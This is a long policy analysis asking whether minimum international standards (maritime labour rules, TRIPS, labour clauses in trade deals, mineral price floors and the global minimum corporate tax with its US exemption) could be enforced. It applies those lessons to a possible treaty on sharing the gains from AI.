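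The order in which countries joined fits this reasoning. Liberia, the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas and Panama were among the first to ratify, even though they earn money by registering foreign owners' ships and might have seemed likely to profit from staying out. More than 100 countries have now ratified, and they register over 90% of the world's shipping by tonnage. The United States has not ratified, but its coast guard offers American ships a voluntary certificate of compliance so that foreign ports are less likely to delay them.

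Inspectors do use their powers. In the first year of the Maritime Labour Convention, from August 2013, members of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a group of mostly European port authorities, detained 113 ships for labour deficiencies under the convention. That was about 17% of all the ships they detained that year. They recorded 46,798 deficiencies of all kinds. Of these, 3,447 concerned the convention, and 160 of those were serious enough to justify detention.

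These figures show that the threat is real, but they don't measure how much seafarers' lives have improved. The number of deficiencies depends on how many ships inspectors visit and what they look for, and crews may be afraid to tell an inspector about unpaid wages. Detaining a ship is also no threat to an owner who no longer wants it. The International Transport Workers' Federation, the seafarers' global union body, counted 312 ships whose owners had abandoned their crews in 2024, affecting 3,133 people. The convention requires insurance against abandonment, which helps crews get home and recover up to four months' wages.

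### What to expect from an AI floor without penalties

A reporting-only AI treaty would probably help most where a government already wants to act. A labour ministry that favours unemployment insurance for displaced workers could use the treaty in arguments with its finance ministry, copy policies that other countries had reported, and ask for technical advice. Strang and Chang's results suggest that richer countries would be more likely to follow through. Poorer countries might ratify in good faith but lack the money to comply.

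The treaty would do less to restrain a government that had a reason to cheat. Labour conventions seem to influence laws more easily than practice, and governments have even more ways to make practice differ from the law in tax. Host countries could all report a 15% minimum tax on AI profits while returning a third of the tax through credits or cheap electricity for data centres. A useful report would have to show what each large AI company earned and paid, in enough detail for others to check. Governments treat such information as confidential, so they might resist disclosing it more than they would resist a high official rate.

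It is also unclear who would complain. Unions complain to the ILO because their members lose when an employer breaks the rules. If the United States undertaxed an AI company, the company and its shareholders would gain, while the losers might be taxpayers in general or people in another country who had never heard of the treaty. User countries and campaign groups would need the right to submit evidence, as unions can at the ILO, and money to pay accountants.

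Reporting without a penalty would work least well for a promise to send money abroad because, unlike a labour standard, such a promise has few beneficiaries who can vote in the country that has to keep it. The UN's aid target already relies on published figures with no penalty, and most rich countries miss it. An AI contribution floor with annual reports might do slightly better if it defined the base and the payment more precisely, but little in the labour record suggests that it would do much better.

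The maritime model is more promising, because countries could apply a minimum standard for AI to any company that sells in their market, whether or not its home country had joined. An AI company needs customers roughly as a ship needs ports. But enforcement would be riskier for a small country that relies on foreign AI. A port that detains a substandard ship can usually get its cargo from another, while a country that turns away a leading AI service may have no equally good substitute, and its own hospitals and firms would be the first to suffer. The European Union could probably take that risk, but Malawi would have to act with other countries or find a milder measure, such as collecting the unpaid amount from the company's local sales.

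## Do trade penalties make minimum standards hold?

A foreign port can detain a ship that falls below minimum maritime standards. Trade agreements can similarly put a whole country's exports at risk. Suppose a country sells $2 billion of clothing a year to the United States duty-free, and the ordinary tariff is 15%. Losing duty-free access would add up to $300 million a year in duties, so the country has good reason to comply with a labour standard that costs its factories $50 million.

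Threats of trade penalties don't always work, even on small exporters. In 2020 the European Union withdrew duty-free access for about a fifth of its imports from Cambodia over political repression and labour abuses, but Cambodia still did not let the banned opposition party return.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) pooled 224 studies and found that treaties on trade and finance were the exception. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make other treaties work better. These findings give some support to trade penalties. But trade treaties mostly give their members something they want, so their success doesn't show that a trade penalty would make a country share money it would rather keep.

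### A floor for patents and copyright

The largest test of a minimum standard backed by trade penalties is TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that took effect with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. Every member must offer patents in all fields of technology for at least 20 years from the application, and protect most copyrighted works for at least 50 years after the author's death. Before TRIPS, dozens of countries refused to patent medicines. Article 1.1 lets governments give more protection than this and leaves them "free to determine the appropriate method" of applying the rules in their own legal systems.

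India soon tested the limits of that freedom. It had until 2005 to start granting patents on medicines, but from 1995 it had to accept and date applications so that inventors would not lose priority to later applicants. India did this through instructions to its patent office. After the United States complained, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1997 that India could choose its own method. But it found the instructions too weak because they contradicted India's Patents Act and might not survive a court challenge. India amended the Act in 1999.

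Most countries brought their laws into line with TRIPS, partly because they could not join the WTO without accepting it. The same package promised poorer countries better access to rich markets for their clothing and farm goods, and a country that lost a dispute and ignored the ruling could face tariffs on unrelated exports. Countries also had time to adjust, with one year for rich countries and five for developing countries, plus up to five more for products they had never patented before. The poorest countries originally had until 2006, but WTO members have repeatedly extended this, most recently to 2034. The record is good partly because the countries that would find compliance hardest have not yet had to comply.

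Governments filed only about 40 complaints under TRIPS in its first 25 years, many of them against rich countries. That may reflect good compliance, but some breaches are also hard to prove. In 2009, a WTO panel rejected a US claim that China's thresholds for prosecuting piracy were too high, because the United States had not produced enough evidence about the Chinese market to show that piracy below the thresholds was on a "commercial scale". An effective tax rate on AI profits would also be harder to check than the length of a patent, which anyone can read in a statute, because the evidence is in company accounts and tax offices.

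### How bilateral deals raised the floor

After TRIPS, the United States signed trade agreements with Jordan, Singapore, Chile, Central American countries and others that required more protection than the TRIPS minimum, such as copyright for 70 years after the author's death, or a period in which makers of generic drugs cannot rely on the original company's trial data. Under TRIPS, a country that gives one member's companies better protection must give it to all members' companies. Each bilateral deal therefore raised protection in the partner country for companies from every member, not just American ones.

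TRIPS still lets governments issue compulsory licences, which allow someone to make a patented product without the owner's consent as long as the owner is paid. Thailand issued several for HIV and heart medicines in 2006 and 2007. The United States then moved Thailand to its priority watch list for intellectual property, partly because of the licences, and the drug company Abbott withdrew its applications to sell several new medicines there.

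This pressure discouraged some governments from using the flexibilities, but it did not end their use. In *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* (2018), 't Hoen and colleagues counted 176 possible uses by 89 countries between 2001 and 2016, of which 100 involved compulsory licences or similar licences for government use. Other governments gave up flexibility with little resistance. A group of mostly poor, French-speaking African countries adopted a stricter common patent law from 2002, years before many of them had to. Deere's *The Implementation Game* attributes this partly to their regional patent office and the foreign experts who advised it.

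The countries with the biggest markets wanted stronger patents, so they used their bargaining power to raise patent standards. Bargaining over AI gains would probably push standards down, because host countries would mostly want to pay less. After signing a contribution floor, a host could offer a user country chips or a security guarantee if that country waives its share. An AI treaty would need to forbid such waivers, or the floor would only be the starting point for private negotiations.

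### Guatemala and "affecting trade"

The first labour dispute to reach a ruling under a trade agreement shows how a few words in the agreement can prevent a penalty. The agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic says that a party must not fail to enforce its labour laws through a "sustained or recurring" course of action or inaction, "in a manner affecting trade". American and Guatemalan unions complained in 2008 that Guatemala let employers dismiss union members illegally, and a panel ruled in June 2017.

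The panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders at eight workplaces, affecting 74 workers, but still ruled in Guatemala's favor. It held that a failure to enforce affects trade only if it gives some competitive advantage to an employer engaged in trade between the parties. The panel could infer an advantage at only one of the eight workplaces, a clothing company called Avandia, and a single instance did not count as sustained or recurring.

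A factory that exports $20 million of shirts a year and ignores an order to rehire ten union organisers might save $40,000 in back pay, or 0.2% of its sales. It saves more because its other workers learn not to ask for a raise, but that saving is hard to measure. The panel did not require exact prices or costs, but it did want evidence about each employer, and the workers who could best provide that evidence had the most to fear from doing so.

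The penalty would have been modest in any case. The agreement capped the yearly fine at $15 million, adjusted for inflation, and the money was meant to improve labour conditions in the offending country. Guatemala risked losing tariff benefits only if it did not pay.

A clause on AI taxation should probably avoid this wording, because user countries would have to prove that a host's low tax on its AI companies had changed who won contracts abroad. They could show much more easily that a company paid 9% when the treaty required 15%.

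### South Korea changed its law without a trade penalty

The EU had more success against South Korea, although their trade agreement has no sanctions for breaches of its labour chapter. Korea had promised to respect the ILO's basic principles, including freedom of association, and to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the fundamental conventions. In January 2021 a panel of experts found that Korea had broken the first promise. Korean law excluded some self-employed, dismissed and unemployed people from its definition of a worker, denied recognition to unions that admitted them, and required union officials to be members of the union.

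The panel also rejected Korea's argument that the EU had to show an effect on trade. The promise to respect the principles covered all workers, and the clause lacked the kind of wording that defeated the case against Guatemala. But the EU lost on ratification. Korea had moved slowly, but the agreement set no deadline, and the panel considered Korea's recent efforts sufficient.

Korea ratified three conventions in April 2021, on forced labour, freedom of association and collective bargaining. It had changed its union law while the case was under way. It did not ratify a fourth, which bans forced labour as a punishment for political views or strikes.

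The EU's complaint probably sped up ratification, but President Moon Jae-in had already promised it. So the case suggests that outside pressure can help a government do what it already favours, but it is weaker evidence that pressure can overcome real opposition. The case does show that a precise promise can achieve more than a vague one backed by a penalty.

### Complaints against single factories

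American negotiators learned from the Guatemalan case. Under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, a panel presumes that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade, and the accused country must prove otherwise. The agreement also lets the United States act against individual factories through the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism.

1. A union, or anyone else, sends American officials evidence that a Mexican factory is denying its workers the right to organise or bargain.
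2. The officials have 30 days to decide whether to ask Mexico to investigate.
3. If Mexico agrees, it has 45 days to report.
4. The governments agree on a plan to put things right, or the United States asks for a panel.
5. If the problem continues, the United States can charge duties on the factory's goods. It can block the goods of repeat offenders.

American officials can also delay the final customs settlement on the factory's goods from the start, so the company faces some uncertainty about its bill before any ruling.

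The first case concerned a General Motors plant in Silao in 2021, where Mexican officials had stopped a vote on the old union contract after finding destroyed ballots. Workers rejected the contract in a new vote, then chose an independent union by a large majority. The union negotiated an 8.5% raise. At Tridonex, a car-parts company, the settlement gave more than $600,000 in severance and back pay to 154 dismissed workers.

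The United States had used the procedure more than 30 times by early 2025, and Canada has its own version with Mexico. American officials credit it with helping tens of thousands of workers and securing more than $5 million in back pay. Governments and companies settled most cases through plans rather than tariffs, which is roughly what a credible threat should produce. But the first panel, on a long strike at the San Martín mine, decided in 2024 that it had no jurisdiction. And VU Manufacturing, a car-parts company that faced two complaints, closed its plant in 2023, and about 400 people lost their jobs.

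An effect on Mexican workers in general is harder to find. Mexico's minimum wage more than doubled after inflation between 2018 and 2025, so rising pay elsewhere may have little to do with the agreement. The clearer change came from conditions that Mexico accepted up front. In 2019 it passed a labour reform that required workers to approve existing union contracts by secret ballot. By the 2023 deadline they had approved only about 30,000 of an estimated 139,000, and the rest lapsed. Employers had signed many of the lapsed contracts with friendly unions without the workers' knowledge. Kim found in *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (2012) that countries similarly improved labour rights before they signed trade agreements with the United States. Countries have the most to gain from complying at that stage, because their partner can still refuse to sign.

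The mechanism is also much harder to use against American factories. Mexico can complain about an American factory only if workers there are owed rights under an enforced order of the National Labor Relations Board, the American labour regulator. So the United States, which has the larger market, wrote a strict procedure that applies mostly to Mexico.

### The $16 wage rule

The USMCA also has a kind of wage floor. To enter duty-free, a car must get 40% of its value, and a truck 45%, from plants where production workers earn an average of at least $16 an hour. Carmakers can meet up to 15 percentage points of this requirement through research spending and by having certain high-wage plants that assemble vehicles or make major parts.

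The rule is unlikely to bring Mexican workers a large raise. A parts plant that pays $5 an hour would have to more than triple its wages before any of its output counted, and a carmaker can comply more cheaply by buying engines or transmissions from an American plant that already pays enough. The $16 wage threshold also does not rise with inflation, so the rule weakens every year.

Carmakers can also ignore the rule and pay the tariff. The ordinary American duty on cars was 2.5%, or $625 on a $25,000 car. Paying it made sense if compliance cost more than that. The duty on pickup trucks was 25%, or $10,000 on a $40,000 truck, so compliance was worth much more.

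In April 2025 the United States added a 25% tariff on imported cars but exempted the U.S. content of cars that met USMCA rules. The total tariff on a $25,000 car with $10,000 of U.S. content would be $3,750 if the car complied and $6,875 if it did not. Complying now saved $3,125, five times as much as before, although the wage rule had not changed. The strength of a minimum standard enforced this way depends on the size of the tariff.

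An AI treaty could copy the rule by requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their data-labelling budget in places that pay $16 an hour. They would presumably move the work from Nairobi to Ohio. A wage floor meant to help workers in user countries has to be close enough to local pay that companies raise wages there instead of leaving.

### What the 2026 review did to the threat

On 1 July 2026 the three governments had to decide whether to extend the USMCA for another 16 years, and the United States declined (Brookings, *USMCA fails to renew*, 2026). The agreement stays in force until 2036 unless the countries strike another deal (CBS News, *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*, 2026), and so do its labour procedure and wage rule. The governments will now review it every year.

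Yearly reviews give the United States more chances to demand changes, but they may also weaken the penalty. A Mexican factory owner deciding whether to tolerate an independent union cares about duty-free access over the life of an investment, and that access is now less certain whatever the owner does. Governments also have less reason to keep their labour promises if they expect to face tariffs anyway. The United States now charges a 50% tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, even though the agreement is still in force (Mendoza, 2026, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*).

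### Promises not to lower standards

Many trade agreements include a non-regression clause, a promise not to weaken existing protections. The EU-UK trade agreement, for example, forbids either side from reducing its labour protection below the level at the end of 2020 "in a manner affecting trade or investment".

Governments have almost never litigated these clauses because violations are hard to prove. The complaining country has to establish what level of protection existed before, show that the other side lowered it, and link the change to trade or investment. Suppose a government shortens notice periods for dismissal but raises redundancy pay. Lawyers could argue for years about whether protection fell overall. If the government keeps the law but hires fewer inspectors, the complainant needs evidence about practice, much as in Guatemala. Some clauses also require proof that the government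 acted in order to attract trade or investment, which ministers rarely state in writing. The EU and the United Kingdom added a remedy that lets either side respond if their standards diverge enough to materially affect trade or investment. Neither side has to prove a reduction to use it, but they can still dispute the effect.

A non-regression clause for AI taxes would also treat countries unevenly. A host country that taxed AI profits at 25% would break it by cutting the rate to 20%, while a haven could stay at 5% forever. Governments might delay raising a tax if they could not lower it later. The clause might still be useful during negotiations, to stop host countries from cutting their rates before a minimum rate took effect.

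### A price floor for critical minerals

In February 2026 the United States proposed a different kind of floor, a minimum price for minerals used in chips, servers and weapons. China produces many of them so cheaply that Western mines struggle to compete. Vice President JD Vance said that reference prices would "operate as a floor" and that "adjustable tariffs" would maintain them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S., EU Advance Work on Critical Minerals Trade*.

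Resources for the Future's *Critical Mineral Policies for Supply Chain Diversification and Price Hedging* describes how such a tariff could work. If the floor for a processed mineral is $50 a kilogram and the world price is $30, members charge a tariff of $20. If the world price rises to $55, they charge nothing. A member that secretly lets its factories buy at $30 gives them an advantage of $20 a kilogram over factories in other member countries, so members are tempted to undercut the floor, as countries are with a tax floor. Members can see whether a government has imposed the tariff, but stopping illegal purchases depends on enforcement.

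Delegations from 55 countries attended the meeting that launched the plan, and the EU, Japan and Mexico each pledged to work towards a binding agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Pitches Mineral Price Floors, Investments to Tackle China* (2026). But in their April action plan, the United States and the EU promised only to "explore" trade measures such as price floors (USTR, *Ambassador Jamieson Greer Announces United States-European Union Action Plan for Critical Minerals*, 2026).

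By mid-June the price floors were still not binding. American officials hoped to offer Japan and the EU binding bilateral agreements by the end of the month, perhaps covering five to ten minerals at first, according to *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces skeptical G7, divided industry* (Payne and Scheyder, 2026). European governments wanted to know who would pay the higher prices and how far down the supply chain the support would go. They also disliked the American plan to calculate the floor with a Pentagon AI model because they thought it would give Washington too much control. France and Canada preferred a bloc led by the G7, while the United States wanted quick bilateral deals that it could expand later.

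Governments had announced more than 50 minerals agreements in the preceding 18 months, but Jamasmie (2026), in *Critical minerals diplomacy surges, but few deals have teeth*, judged most of them weak. These governments had difficulty even though they share a rival and broadly want the same result. The parties to a treaty on AI gains would disagree about its purpose as well as about who calculates the number.

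### Excluding countries from the AI trade

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a trade penalty for AI. A new International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries, rather than companies, that have and enforce adequate rules. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and models to uncertified countries.

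Trager and colleagues' scheme borrows from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, but it cannot ground them. The United States runs its own checks against the same standards and can prohibit airlines from operating there if their home country fails. Like TRIPS, the scheme would leave governments free to choose their own regulations. A poor country could ask the new organisation to monitor its companies instead of building an expensive agency itself.

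Trager and colleagues' most interesting idea is to penalize countries that don't enforce the rules. Enforcement usually fails because each government would rather leave the burden to another. Under the stronger version of their proposal, a country would lose its own certificate if it did not apply the trade restrictions. If certified country A kept buying AI services from uncertified country B, the other members would have to restrict trade with A as well. Enforcement would become the default, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid it. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that if a few large markets left, others could follow and the agreement might end.

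The certification proposal is designed for safety and leaves the sharing of AI's benefits to the same organisation or a separate one, without an enforceable amount. A treaty could also require a minimum contribution for a certificate. That requirement would be harder to justify under trade law than the safety conditions, because WTO rules allow exceptions to protect human life and health but not to raise money for other countries.

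The import ban would also be hard to enforce. Customs officers can check whether a plane comes from a certified country, but they could not tell by looking at a washing machine whether an uncertified model helped write its software. Trager and colleagues point to techniques for tracing digital products. These might work for a model that a company sells directly, but they seem much less likely to work for every good that AI helped to design. A realistic ban would therefore probably cover only AI services and perhaps a short list of products.

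Chips are easier to control because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. Existing export-control groups use a "no undercut" policy, under which members do not sell what another member has refused to sell, to try to stop buyers from shopping around. With a similar policy, the chip-making countries could put heavy pressure on a country that wanted to build its own AI. But the United States is one of those countries, and most of the others are its allies. Control over access to chips and models therefore mainly gives host countries leverage over everyone else. It could make a user country adopt safety rules, but it would not make the United States pay into a fund unless the Netherlands, Taiwan and others were willing to withhold their part of the supply chain.

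### Could a penalty work on a host country?

User countries can bargain by threatening to exclude a host country's AI companies from their markets. Suppose the host country in the earlier contribution-floor example, which owes $10 billion a year, has AI companies that earn 25 cents of profit on each dollar of foreign sales. The profit they would lose from exclusion depends on how many user countries take part.

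| Countries that exclude the host's AI companies | Yearly sales lost | Yearly profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| One poor country | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| One middle-sized economy | $5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| A large coalition | $40 billion | $10 billion |

On these assumptions, user countries would have to put $40 billion of sales at risk before paying became cheaper. That would probably require the EU or several other large economies. The host could also retaliate, as the United States has threatened over other countries' taxes. A company that expects its foreign sales to grow quickly would care about more than one year's profit, so a smaller coalition might be enough. Its members would still have to do without the services, though.

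The WTO's record against the United States suggests that size matters a good deal.

| Winner | American measure | Yearly value set by arbitrators | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Letting many bars and shops play music without paying copyright fees | About €1.2 million | Paid $3.3 million to cover three years and kept the law |
| Antigua and Barbuda | Restrictions on foreign online gambling | $21 million | Kept the restrictions |
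| Brazil | Cotton subsidies | Varied, about $829 million in 2010 | Paid Brazil's cotton industry, then changed its programmes and settled for another $300 million in 2014 |

Antigua won permission to suspend American companies' intellectual property rights up to a value of $21 million, because tariffs on its few American imports would mostly have hurt Antiguans. It has not used that permission. Brazil threatened to impose tariffs on American goods and suspend some intellectual property rights, and the United States settled before either took effect. Brazil was a much larger market, so its threat was more believable.

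A country that brings a trade dispute can no longer count on getting a final ruling. The losing government can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments.

An AI treaty could still authorise the same kind of retaliation directly. Suspending intellectual property rights works well for films or medicines, because local companies can copy them once the law allows it. It would do less against an AI company that keeps its model on its own servers, where local companies can't get the file to copy it. Suspending these rights might be more useful if it let local developers train their own models on the foreign model's outputs, which AI companies' terms usually forbid, but the company could still respond by cutting off access.

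## Can the countries that host AI companies be bound?

Congress never adopted the global minimum tax, but the tax's backstop rule still let other countries where an American group had staff and assets collect the top-up tax that the United States had not. President Trump won an exemption for American companies within a year of returning to office. How he won it is the best evidence so far on whether other governments can hold a host country to a minimum standard it rejects.

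### How the United States got out

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump signed an order declaring that the 2021 global minimum corporate tax deal had "no force or effect" in the United States (Dawn, *Where the global minimum corporate tax deal stands now*, 2026). The threats of retaliation mattered more than the order, which had little legal effect because the deal had never become American law.

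House Republicans wrote a retaliatory tax, section 899, into the main budget bill of 2025. It would have imposed extra taxes on residents of countries whose taxes the United States considered discriminatory, according to Simmons & Simmons' *G7 statement on application of Pillar Two to US* (2025). In the House version, the rate would have risen by five percentage points a year, up to 20 points above the normal rate. A French investor who paid 15% on American dividends under a tax treaty would have paid 20% in the first year and 25% in the second. Most of the people facing the extra tax had nothing to do with the minimum tax, but they would have complained to their governments.

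On 28 June 2025 the G7 (2025) accepted that American corporate groups should be exempt from the parent-country rule and the backstop rule on "both their domestic and foreign profits". Its statement calls the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the understanding. Congress then passed the budget bill without the section.

Some 28 countries expressed serious concerns about the American proposal, according to *The US Threat to Global Tax Reform* (2025) by ICRICT, a commission co-chaired by the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Jayati Ghosh. These countries, which included the G7 members Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, feared among other things that their own companies would face a stricter tax than their American competitors. The 147 members of the Inclusive Framework, the OECD-led forum that oversees the minimum tax, still agreed to the side-by-side arrangement on 5 January 2026.

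### The tests for an exemption

Formally, any country can apply. Wolters Kluwer sets out what its tax system must contain:

- **Tax on profits at home.** The ordinary corporate rate must be at least 20%, after adjusting for regional taxes and special rates. A minimum tax of at least 15% must cover a substantial part of the income of large multinationals. There must be no material risk that groups based there pay less than 15% on their domestic profits.
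- **Tax on profits abroad.** The country must tax its companies' foreign profits whether or not they bring the money home, and have its own rules against profit shifting. Again, there must be no material risk of an effective rate below 15%.
- **Credit for foreign top-up taxes.** The country must credit other countries' domestic top-up taxes on the same terms as other foreign taxes.

These laws had to be in place by 1 January 2026. The Inclusive Framework will assess later laws in 2027 or 2028, according to PwC's *OECD publishes Pillar Two side by side system*. A country that meets only the domestic tests can get a narrower exemption, under which the backstop does not apply to the profits its companies earn at home.

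The United States has a 21% corporate rate, a 15% minimum tax on the accounting profits of companies that earn more than $1 billion a year, and a tax on the profits of foreign subsidiaries. Few other countries have this combination. Ireland's 12.5% rate and Singapore's 17% rate are too low, and most European countries do not tax their multinationals' worldwide income as broadly. China's ordinary rate is 25%, but it has no minimum tax that would qualify.

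It is less obvious how the United States passes the test on foreign profits. Dawn gives the US minimum rate on these profits as 12.6%, while Galendi Junior (2026), in *We Are in Antarctica*, puts it closer to 14%. The figures differ because a company that pays no foreign tax owes 12.6%, but the United States credits only 90% of foreign taxes, so a company must pay 14% abroad to owe nothing at home. Either way, the rate is below 15%. The United States can pass only because the test is about "material risk" and many companies also pay higher taxes in some of the countries where they operate.

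### Which profits stay exposed

The American tax combines a company's foreign profits from all countries, whereas the global minimum tax applies to each country separately. Suppose an AI group's subsidiary in a tax haven earns 100 in licence fees. The haven charges no ordinary profit tax, and the subsidiary has no staff or servers there. The table compares an American group with a European one whose home country applies the parent-country rule.

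| Total tax on the haven profit of 100 | European group | American group |
|---|---|---|
| The group has no other foreign profit | 15 | 12.6 |
| The group also earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 30% | 15 | 0 |
| The haven adopts a domestic top-up tax | 15 | 15 |

In the middle row, the American minimum tax on foreign profits of 200 is 25.2. The group has already paid 30 in the high-tax country and can credit 27 of it, so it owes nothing more. Its average foreign rate is exactly 15%, although it pays no tax on the haven profit. The European group would pay 45 in total on the same profits, 50% more.

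The tax other countries can collect from an American AI company therefore depends on where it books its profits. Profits booked by a subsidiary in Ireland or Singapore are still subject to that country's domestic top-up tax, while those booked by a Cayman subsidiary are subject only to the American tax. Koch and colleagues list both the Cayman Islands and Bermuda among the ten largest destinations of American investment, and neither has a domestic top-up tax. Bermuda's new 15% corporate tax on large groups narrows the gap there. Koch and colleagues also cite research finding that the American tax on foreign profits has not significantly reduced profit shifting, though its rate was lower in the years studied.

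Neither collection rule now applies to profits booked in the United States. This may be the most important part of the exemption for AI, because a company can serve customers in most countries from California. It pays the ordinary 21% rate on some of that income, but American law taxes certain export income at about 14% and lets companies immediately deduct much of their spending on research and equipment. The backstop could have recovered part of the difference starting in 2026.

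The exemption depends on where the group's ultimate parent company is. An AI company from elsewhere could gain the exemption by selling itself to an American group. Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Working on Continuity Guidance for 'Side-by-Side' Deal* (2026) reported that in March 2026 officials were still writing guidance on what happens when groups "fall in and out" of the system. The exemption is not retroactive, so American groups remain subject to the old rules for earlier years, according to Grant Thornton's *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed*.

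### A rescue or a surrender

The OECD (2026) announced that the package would "preserve the gains achieved so far" and protect each country's first right to tax income earned in its territory. This claim has some merit. The American proposal had included a "push-down", which would have treated American tax on a subsidiary's profits as if the subsidiary had paid it locally. If a subsidiary earned 100 and paid 5 in a low-tax country, the United States would collect another 8.1. With the push-down, the low-tax country would count 13.1 as already paid and could add only 1.9. The final package keeps the push-down out of domestic top-up taxes, so the country can collect the full 10 and the United States has to credit it.

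The United States therefore accepted that other governments may tax American subsidiaries up to the minimum before it taxes them itself. This preserves much of the original deal. The OECD estimates that the current framework will raise effective tax rates by 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points on average, and by 5.5 to 6.9 points in investment hubs. Governments might well have done worse by keeping the backstop and facing section 899, or by repealing it and getting no commitments in return.

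Gabriel Zucman of the EU Tax Observatory nonetheless called the changes "pathetic". The backstop was meant to deal with headquarters countries that refused to take part, but governments exempted the United States, the most important country to refuse. The United States did not have to strengthen its own tax in return. The budget bill that dropped section 899 set the US minimum tax on foreign profits at 12.6%, below the 13.125% that earlier law had scheduled for 2026.

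The minimum tax survived where a country could tax profits booked in its own territory, but failed where it relied on governments taxing another country's companies over that country's objections. This hurts user countries where American AI companies have customers but no subsidiary. Those countries might have wanted other governments to tax the companies' low-taxed profits, which is now harder to do.

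The Inclusive Framework's members have promised to review the combined system by 2029 and take corrective action if they find substantial risks. But the Framework works by consensus, so the United States could presumably block any change to its own treatment. In principle, the United States would stop meeting the tests if Congress cut the ordinary corporate rate below 20%. Other governments would then have to decide whether to apply the rules to American companies again, and if they did, the threat of retaliation might return.

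### Could exemptions spread?

In Koch and colleagues' data, a government is 7.7 percentage points more likely to have a domestic top-up tax for each of its main investor countries that applies the parent-country rule. If that link is causal and three of a country's ten main investors replaced the rule with an exemption, its chance of having the tax would fall by about 23 points.

The American exemption doesn't change that count, because the United States never adopted the parent-country rule. The exemption did remove the threat of the backstop, but the backstop first took effect in 2025, so countries had had little time to respond to it. The larger danger for adoption is that countries that now apply the parent-country rule will seek exemptions too.

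A haven's incentive to keep its top-up tax also depends on which American companies it hosts. For a company with no other foreign profit, the top-up raises the total tax from 12.6% to 15% of profit, so the haven collects 15% while the company pays only 2.4 percentage points more. For a company with plenty of highly taxed profit elsewhere, the same top-up costs the full 15%. A haven that mainly wants to attract the second kind of company has good reason to stay out or repeal the tax.

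So far there is no sign of governments rushing to leave. In January the OECD's register listed 44 recognised parent-country rules and 46 domestic top-up taxes, according to IBFD's *OECD Issues Tax Report to G20 Finance Ministers, Central Bank Governors* (2026). RegFollower later reported 50 domestic top-up taxes, after the Bahamas, Kenya, Kuwait and Oman completed the recognition process. Those four had passed their laws before the American exemption, so the increase shows that they are keeping the tax, but not that the new system is attracting more countries.

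Brazil's revenue authority confirmed in April that the country has asked for its own exemption (Bloomberg Tax's *Brazil Seeks OECD Approval for Global Minimum Tax Exemptions* (2026)). Brazil looks like a stronger candidate than the United States. It introduced a domestic minimum tax in 2025, and it taxes its companies' foreign profits at a combined rate of 34%, often even when another country has already taxed them heavily. Exempting Brazilian groups would therefore cost other governments little. Galendi Junior worries that an exemption would give Brazil's government another excuse not to reform its tax on foreign profits. Congress had told the government to propose a reform within six months, but the government never did.

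TaxProf Blog's *Brazil Asks for Its Own Side-by-Side Exemption* (2026) is more concerned that other countries will follow. It argues that each request changes other countries' incentives, particularly those of India and China, and that the system could even collapse. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the Inclusive Framework applies the tests. If it exempted only countries that tax as heavily as Brazil, the minimum would remain in effect. But a country with a weak minimum tax could cite the American 12.6% and ask for the same treatment. In July 2026, Koch and colleagues still described the United States as the only exempt country.

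### China's position

China's delegation to the OECD objected to special treatment for one country, arguing that it violates "the principle of fair competition" and that countries in similar circumstances should be treated equally, according to ICRICT. But China has not adopted the minimum tax either, and its multinationals remain formally exposed to other countries' collection rules because China has no exemption.

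Some large Chinese companies do business almost entirely in China and report no material subsidiaries in countries that apply the minimum tax. Koch and colleagues conclude that the tax's effect on such companies depends mostly on what China decides. A Chinese AI developer that earns its money at home and lets foreigners download its models for free would be in the same position. Other countries could use its models every day and still have no profits, local staff or sales to tax, so China would be hard to bind even if it never threatened anyone.

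### Pressure on digital taxes

A user country that cannot collect through the minimum tax might tax sales instead. Several governments already do this to large technology companies through digital services taxes, which typically apply to local revenue from advertising, online marketplaces or social media. In 2025 the rates ranged from 2% in the United Kingdom to 7.5% in Turkey, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). Most of these taxes were not designed for AI subscriptions, but a source tax on AI would fall on some of the same companies, and the US government would probably react much as it has to digital services taxes.

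The main US weapon is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices and impose tariffs in response. During Trump's first term, the office investigated Austria, France, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom, among others. The United States suspended retaliation while governments negotiated a replacement, but those talks have produced nothing, a complaint made in ITIF's *Administration Should Do the Same for Digital Protectionism* (2026). In February 2025 the White House authorised the office to reopen most of these cases. Trump later threatened countries that kept their taxes on big tech companies with "substantial additional Tariffs" (Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*).

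Canada gave in fastest. Trump broke off trade talks on Friday 27 June 2025. By late Sunday, hours before companies had to start paying its digital services tax, Canada had announced that it would scrap the tax, according to Reuters' *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance stalled trade talks with U.S* (2025). The Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) said the aim was to support those negotiations. The talks resumed, but the concession did not end the trade dispute, and the United States now charges a 50% tariff on some Canadian goods.

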